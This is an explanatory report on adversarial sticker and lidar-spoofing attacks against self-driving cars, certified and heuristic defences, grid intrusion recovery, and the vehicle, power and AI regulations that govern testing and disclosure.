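The network processed about 32 scans per second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough because driving software typically processes 10 to 20. But most lidars discard the recordings the network uses, so a carmaker would probably need a modified sensor.

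### How masking can guarantee an answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no sticker up to a given size can change the model's answer, whatever its pattern or position. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a widely used method of this kind, which works in four steps:

1. The software covers part of the picture with a blank square and asks the model to name the sign. It repeats this with the square in other positions, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any possible sticker.
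2. If all the answers agree, the software accepts that answer. The sticker can't have influenced all of them, because one of the squares covered it.
3. If some answers differ from the majority, the software takes each picture that gave a minority answer and adds a second square in every position. If the answer never changes, the software accepts it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, the software accepts the majority answer.

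Suppose a sticker makes the model read a 30 sign as 80. When a square covers the sticker, the model reads 30, and it still reads 30 wherever the software adds a second square, so the software accepts 30. If 80 is the minority reading instead, at least one position of the second square will cover the sticker and change the reading to 30, so the software rejects 80.

The proof requires the model to read the clean sign correctly under every pair of squares:

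f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y for all i and j

Here x is the clean picture, y is the correct answer, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the two squares that cover parts of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to German road signs. It assumed a sticker that covers 2.4% of the picture, which would be about 9 centimetres wide on a 60-centimetre sign that fills the frame. With 36 positions for the square, the model has to pass 36 × 37/2 = 666 checks for each sign, each with one or two squares.

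With ordinary training, the larger model had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%, because a square in the middle can hide the digits or symbol that identify the sign. In a smaller model, the error rate was about 3% with a square at the edge, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central squares. The smaller model had no certificates for any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the models on pictures partly covered by the same squares, which raised the larger model's certified accuracy to 60.0%. But the retrained model with masking misread 6.3% of signs without stickers, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary model without a defence. This is a serious drawback because most signs a car passes have no adversarial sticker.

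### Speed, and certificates on the road

Masking is slow because the model has to examine many versions of each picture. In one test, *PatchCleanser* took 672 milliseconds per picture, and a car at 60 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, found a way to make it much faster. The first part of their model examines small regions of the picture separately, so a sticker can spoil only some of the intermediate results. The software then masks these results instead of the picture, which means that the slowest part of the model runs only once. They compared the methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a patch that covers 2% of the picture:

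| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

The fastest version runs almost as fast as a system with no defence, but its certified accuracy is 17 percentage points lower than that of the most robust version. These speeds are for a workstation graphics card, whereas a car's computer has to run other tasks at the same time.

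Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on the same benchmark with only one round of masking, but their published voting rule doesn't seem to guarantee the right answer. They arrange the squares so that exactly six cover any possible sticker. If the answers differ, the software accepts one that appears exactly six times, or otherwise the majority answer. Suppose the sticker also fails to change the answer under one square that doesn't cover it, so the right answer appears seven times. If all the remaining squares give the same wrong answer, the software would accept that answer by majority.

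Their figure is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues report for a method that only detects patches, so it may reflect how often the software could detect a patch rather than how often it could recover the right answer.

On the road, a car's pictures may also already contain a sticker. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the older masking methods can't certify such a picture if the sticker has fooled the model. These methods require the model to give the same answer for every masked version as for the whole picture, but it gives a different answer when the mask hides the sticker.

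The method uses up to four squares at once. It gave the right answer and a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures that had fooled the undefended model with a sticker covering 0.5% of the picture. For stickers covering 2%, the figure was 24.8%. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a whole car

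These certificates apply to a model that names the main object in a picture, but a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. *DetectorGuard* (2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (2022) extend certified defences to detectors, but only against patches that hide objects, not against posters that make a detector report signs that aren't there.

The guarantees also depend on the size and number of stickers the developer expected. An attacker can use a larger sticker, several stickers or a poster over the whole sign. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, two rival methods could not certify any picture against two patches that each covered 4.6% of it. Projected light can change the whole sign, so no small square would cover the altered area.

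The certificate doesn't guarantee that the car will respond safely to a correct reading, such as by braking in time. It also doesn't cover false data from the car's lidar or positioning system. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches, so their results don't show how the defence would work with a real camera.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences come without a proof, so researchers have to test them by attacking them. If the attacker in the test ignores the defence, the result can be far too optimistic. An attacker who knows about it can include it in the search for a pattern:

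maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y)

Here g is the defence, which cleans the picture before the model f processes it, and L measures how wrong f's answer is. The attacker searches for a change δ that still works after the cleaning.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 types of patches. One of them, SAC, uses a neural network to find patches so that the software can remove them. Attackers who took SAC into account bypassed it easily. PAD, which relies on properties that patches have in common, held up better, but it took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 60 km/h would travel 500 metres.

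Even lighter defences can be slow on small computers. *PatchBlock* (2026) reports running times of 0.3 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the device, and describes them as feasible for real-time use. But a car moving at 60 km/h travels 23 metres in 1.4 seconds.

A certificate holds even against attackers who know the defence, because the proof applies to every possible pattern. Saxena and colleagues also tested actual patches, and the retrained model with masking identified 85.7% of signs correctly, but they had designed those patches against the model without masking. An attacker who designed patches against the whole system might lower that figure, but not below the certified 60.0% if they used one patch of the permitted size.

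### Checking whether the data make sense

Consistency checks flag objects that break the laws of physics or appear on only one sensor. For example, a real car blocks a lidar's laser, so the lidar should record few points behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced CARLO, a program that uses such patterns to reject false objects, but it also rejected 0.5% of real ones. These errors are dangerous because the self-driving car may then ignore a real vehicle in its path.

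When Hallyburton and colleagues tested CARLO again a year later, it stopped simple false objects only when they were close in front of the car. It was also vulnerable to attacks that hide real objects. Another program, ShadowCatcher, checks the empty area, or shadow, behind each object. It performed poorly even against simple attacks because it could not reliably estimate shadows from noisy data.

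Another defence is to check whether detected objects move plausibly, as *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) does for lidar. An object that jumps 5 metres between two scans a tenth of a second apart would have to be travelling at 180 km/h. An attacker can avoid such obvious jumps by moving the false points smoothly.

Comparing sensors requires a decision about how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose a camera and a lidar both estimate the distance to a vehicle ten times a second. Their normal disagreement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and an attack adds 2 metres:

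| Disagreement that triggers an alarm | False alarms | Attacks missed in a single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 27 a minute | 2% |
| 1.5 m | 1.6 a minute | 16% |
| 2 m | One every 26 minutes | 50% |

The software can reduce false alarms by waiting for several disagreements in a row, but this delays its response. Waiting also helps less if the errors come in runs.

An alarm doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Yahia and colleagues point out that these checks assume sensors rarely disagree without an attack. Their mirrors create a plausible lidar object that the camera can't see, but a camera can also miss a real object in the dark. If the car always trusts the camera, it may hit something that only the lidar detected.

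*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing a car's lidar scan with those of nearby cars. If another car can see through the place where the first scan shows an object, the object is probably false. If the other car detects an object that is missing from the first scan, an attack may be hiding it. The team tested this only in simulation and assumed that a spoofing device could affect just one lidar. The method needs another car with a view of the same place, and false shared data can also cause needless braking.

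### Collision checks and safe stops

An independent collision check can override the main driving software when the planned path would hit something. It can be much simpler than that software, which makes it easier to test. But it needs data that the same attack hasn't corrupted, or it may approve the dangerous path.

The study of shared lidar scans includes a controller that calculates the area each obstacle occupies or hides from view, then steers the car around that area. The study proves that this area contains the obstacle under certain assumptions, for example that no other object's occupied area overlaps it. The controller can't protect the car from an obstacle that is missing from every available scan.

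A car could stop when it can't resolve a disagreement between its sensors, but stopping may be what the attacker wants. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks, several attacks on cameras, lidar and radar cause needless braking. A car that stops at every suspicious signal gives an attacker an easy way to block a road or cause a rear-end collision.

Slowing down first is often a better response. With the braking and delay assumed in the earlier examples, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only 14 metres from 40 km/h. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² slows it from 60 to 40 km/h in less than three seconds. It travels about 39 metres in that time, so this helps only if the possible obstacle is far enough away. If the obstacle is closer, the car must either brake hard or risk a collision.

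If the doubt remains, the car should leave the traffic lane before it stops, and it needs at least one sensor that is still reliable to do so. Fleet operators also have to prepare for many cars stopping at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

### Separation and recovery in power grids

Grid operators can limit an intrusion by controlling which devices may communicate. After the intruders in Poland crossed a shared mobile network to reach the smaller heat and power plant, CERT Polska recommended blocking all but necessary connections between devices on such networks. It also advised plants to accept only connections on an approved list and to close administrative services to the shared network. Staff have to spend time identifying every connection the plant needs and keeping the list up to date.

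Stronger authentication could have made it harder for the attackers to get in. The wind and solar farms, the larger heat and power plant and the manufacturing company all allowed remote logins without multi-factor authentication, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access*. A second factor, such as a code from a phone, stops an intruder who has only a password, but it may not stop one who exploits a flaw in the login device.

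Grid equipment can also authenticate commands and readings to reject forged ones. Authentication doesn't help if an intruder takes over the genuine control software, as in the Ukrainian outage of October 2022, or if the meter itself sends false readings. The moving-target defence makes false readings easier to detect but doesn't stop forged commands.

Monitoring might have given the smaller Polish plant a week's warning. The intruders began scanning the shared network on 18 December, 11 days before the attack. They later tried to log in to the plant's firewall, failed, and tried again after three days. On Sunday 21 December, they scanned the plant's internal network. CERT Polska recommends watching for unusual traffic and sending copies of the logs to a central system. Those copies could also have preserved evidence that the recovery erased.

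The plant's recovery depended on backups, which staff began to reload while the intruders were still in the network. An intruder with that much access might also alter or delete backups, so a plant needs an offline copy. It should also cut off the intruder before reconnecting repaired equipment.

A utility needs backups of its communication devices' settings as well as its control programs, and staff who can reach the devices in person. The intruders had also changed the passwords and network addresses of ten communication devices at the plant, probably to slow the recovery.

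Manual operation can keep power flowing while repairs continue, as it did in Ukraine in 2015, but it requires enough trained people. Suppose an attack disables the remote controls at 30 substations, and a crew needs two hours for each, including travel. Five crews would need 12 hours to cover them all, so the utility has to decide in advance which substations come first. A drill can test that plan and reveal outdated backups or missing keys. Drills take staff time, and a realistic test of a power plant may also reduce its output.

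## Who must test for these attacks and report them?

Carmakers that sell in Europe must assess and test their vehicles against cyberattacks, but the rules don't specifically require a test with an altered road sign or a laser aimed at the lidar. US rules require companies to report serious crashes of automated cars, whatever the cause. Large power companies must report serious intrusions within hours or a day, but many small wind and solar sites are exempt. The EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples, but it applies to cars only indirectly, and its requirements for AI in electricity supply don't apply until December 2027.

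### Vehicle approval in Europe

The main international rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

A manufacturer first needs a cybersecurity management certificate, which is valid for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, it must also provide a risk assessment, a description of the vehicle's protections and the results of its own tests. A national approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, checks these documents and tests a vehicle. Those tests focus on the risks the manufacturer rated as high, so an authority may never test for a sticker attack that the manufacturer considers unlikely.

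The regulation lists threats that every assessment must consider, including false satellite signals, interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", and the use of a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The list does not mention altered signs, projected light, lidar or AI perception. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so they can't dismiss a well-documented lidar attack just because it isn't listed. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer might argue that a sticker on a sign is not such a threat.

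The listed protections also suit networks better than physical signals. A car must verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but a printed sign carries no digital signature. The protection listed for interference with sensors is security controls on systems with remote access, which would do little against a laser. If a listed protection is unsuitable, the manufacturer has to find another. The regulation suggests comparing data from different sources to detect false sensor data, but only for threats such as falsified mileage or speed records.

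Manufacturers must report new attacks at least once a year and confirm that their protections still work. The authority can demand improvements or withdraw the certificate. Vehicles must also support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks, which could help investigators recognise when an attack caused a crash. Outsiders see little of this, because authorities keep manufacturers' technical information confidential and share their own assessment methods through a secure database.

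The regulation also has a gap for robotaxis, because it requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a fleet operator is a customer. In April 2026, the UK proposed extending the regulation to cover threats that reach a car through an operator's compromised systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

### Deliberate attacks and ordinary misreadings

ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. VicOne, which sells vehicle security products, describes it as widely used to meet the UN regulation. Under the standard, engineers list what an attack could harm, trace the ways an attacker could cause that harm, and rate each by severity and difficulty. They can include lidar spoofing in this analysis, but the standard does not set a maximum attack success rate.

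ISO 21448 deals with unsafe behaviour when nothing has broken, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. Engineers look for conditions that cause such mistakes, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a dirty or faded sign but not one that someone has altered to make the camera misread it.

Sticker attacks could therefore go untested. The safety team might exclude them because they are deliberate, and the security team might exclude them because they don't involve breaking into the car's electronics. Tests with ordinary dirt and damage are a poor substitute, because the study of the altered traffic cone found that random changes fool detectors far less often than designed ones.

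### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, as Bode points out in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. In July 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for one, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A month earlier, it had withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

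NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report serious crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report within five days of learning about the crash. Serious crashes include those involving a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For cars at Level 3 or above, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and send monthly reports of many lesser crashes. The penalty for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

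These criteria depend on the outcome, so a crash caused by a sticker or laser counts like any other. When a false obstacle makes a car brake and the vehicle behind hits it, the company must report the crash if the damage is serious enough. But it doesn't have to report a needless stop without a collision. The company may also not know that an attack caused the crash.

Reports about driver-assistance cars are less complete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that many of these cars record or transmit little data, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive, so the data alone can't show whether one company's cars crash more often per mile than another's.

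NHTSA's strongest power is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and repair the cars for free. A software flaw can lead to a recall before any criminal is known to have used it, as happened with Jeep in 2015. It remains unsettled whether vulnerability to a sticker is also a defect, and there appears to have been no recall over such a vulnerability.

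The agency already treats perception failures as a safety problem. In July 2026, it warned developers about driverless cars that failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Testing for those failures could also reveal some weaknesses an attacker might exploit.

The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025, restricts suppliers but doesn't require carmakers to test their cars. From model year 2027, it bans passenger cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies with close ties to China or Russia. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule could make hidden access by a supplier less likely, but it doesn't stop false signals from outside the car. It also doesn't cover lidars themselves.

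### Electricity rules and their size thresholds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets compulsory cybersecurity standards, called the critical infrastructure protection standards, for the main power grid. In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers many essential industries and takes effect through national laws, while a 2024 network code covers electricity companies that matter for cross-border power flows.

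| | NERC standards | NIS2 | EU network code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar producers covered | Sites above 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA) that connect at 100 kilovolts or more | Generally companies with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Those that national authorities identify as important |
| First report of a serious incident | Within one hour of deciding that it is reportable, for more important systems | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within four hours of deciding that it is reportable |
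| Next reports | Within seven days of new findings | A fuller report within 72 hours and a final one a month later | Further information as it becomes available |

NERC categorises sites by their importance. A power plant is usually in the lowest category if it has less than 1,500 megawatts at one location. Owners of more important systems must check them for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, and regional organisations audit these owners. Sites in the lowest category need basic protections and a response plan, but they have no one-hour reporting deadline.

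Under NIS2, a company's size depends on its staff and finances rather than its megawatts. If a 20-megawatt solar farm produces the equivalent of 1,000 hours at full power each year and sells its electricity at €60 per megawatt-hour, it earns €1.2 million a year. On the same assumptions, it would need about 167 megawatts to earn €10 million. An independent owner with few employees could therefore run a fairly large farm without reaching the threshold. A farm that belongs to a large energy group is more likely to be covered, because the calculation normally includes linked companies. Governments can also include smaller companies in special cases, such as when a company is the only provider of an essential service.

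These thresholds mostly apply to sites or companies individually, but an attacker can hit many at once. Thirty independent 20-megawatt farms total 600 megawatts, yet each could fall below both the NERC and NIS2 thresholds. The attackers in Poland disabled equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in one day. Poland had not yet written NIS2 into national law at the time.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to the equipment that small sites use. Since September 2026, manufacturers of connected products such as solar inverters and industrial controllers have had to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. From December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings. That should make shared factory passwords less common, but it won't change those on equipment already installed.

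All these rules focus on intrusion. NERC's standards require utilities to protect real-time data sent between control centres against unauthorised changes, but that requirement doesn't cover readings sent from a substation. The standards also don't require utilities to test whether their state estimation would detect false readings that agree with each other.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component protects equipment or people, so a model that shuts down a power line to prevent damage could qualify. An ordinary demand-forecasting model or an assistant that reviews maintenance requests probably wouldn't.

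The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with protection, where appropriate, against tampered training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. This covers adversarial examples more directly than any of the vehicle or grid rules above. For electricity, the provider can assess its own system without an outside inspector. It will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.

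The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the start dates for the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for electricity systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The requirements cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Some older grid models could therefore remain exempt for years.

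Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Cars are regulated separately. Under Article 109 of the *EU AI Act*, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes new vehicle-approval rules for AI safety components. The 2028 date therefore doesn't by itself oblige a carmaker to test for adversarial examples. That obligation would have to come from later vehicle rules, whose wording will determine whether carmakers must actually test their cars or only submit more documents.

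### How researchers disclose flaws

Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and allow time for a repair, often about 90 days, before they publish. That can be enough for a website flaw, like the one Subaru fixed within a day, but a weakness in perception may require a retrained model or a different sensor. In countries that apply the UN regulation, the manufacturer must also notify the approval authority of any change that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity performance.

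The manufacturer may not accept that the problem is a security flaw, as Tesla's reply to the study of emergency lights showed. A researcher can still contact NHTSA, which takes safety complaints from anyone.

In their 2025 study of four commercial cars, Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer of the vulnerable car about the two successful sticker attacks. Their paper names five models but, under an agreement with the companies, doesn't say which four the team tested or which results belong to which car. Owners of the car that missed the stop signs therefore can't identify it from the paper or check whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

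### Should researchers publish attack details?

Publication lets other researchers check a result. Without the original code, Wang and colleagues could only approximate the attacks they tested. Their version of one attack succeeded 84.5% of the time on the original model, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. Such a difference makes it harder to judge whether results from a later test on a real car apply to the original attack. Developers also need working attacks to test their defences, and public evidence pressures companies that might otherwise ignore a private report.

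The case against publication is stronger for printed patterns than for many software flaws. Designing a pattern takes expertise, but anyone with a suitable printer can copy a finished one. A company can often fix a software flaw before publication, but some cars may stay on the road for years with a vulnerable camera or lidar.

Keeping the code private slows attackers down but may not stop experts. Those rebuilt attacks suggest as much, although advice from the original teams helped. A sensible compromise is to publish how an attack works, the test conditions, the success rates and the defences, but share finished patterns only with manufacturers and established researchers. Someone would then have to decide who qualifies, which could exclude capable independent researchers.

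Wang and colleagues, by contrast, planned to release their code and data but concealed which car was vulnerable. The concealment protects the car's drivers only until someone else tests the same models, but naming the car would have helped attackers more than owners, who could do little except watch for stop signs themselves.
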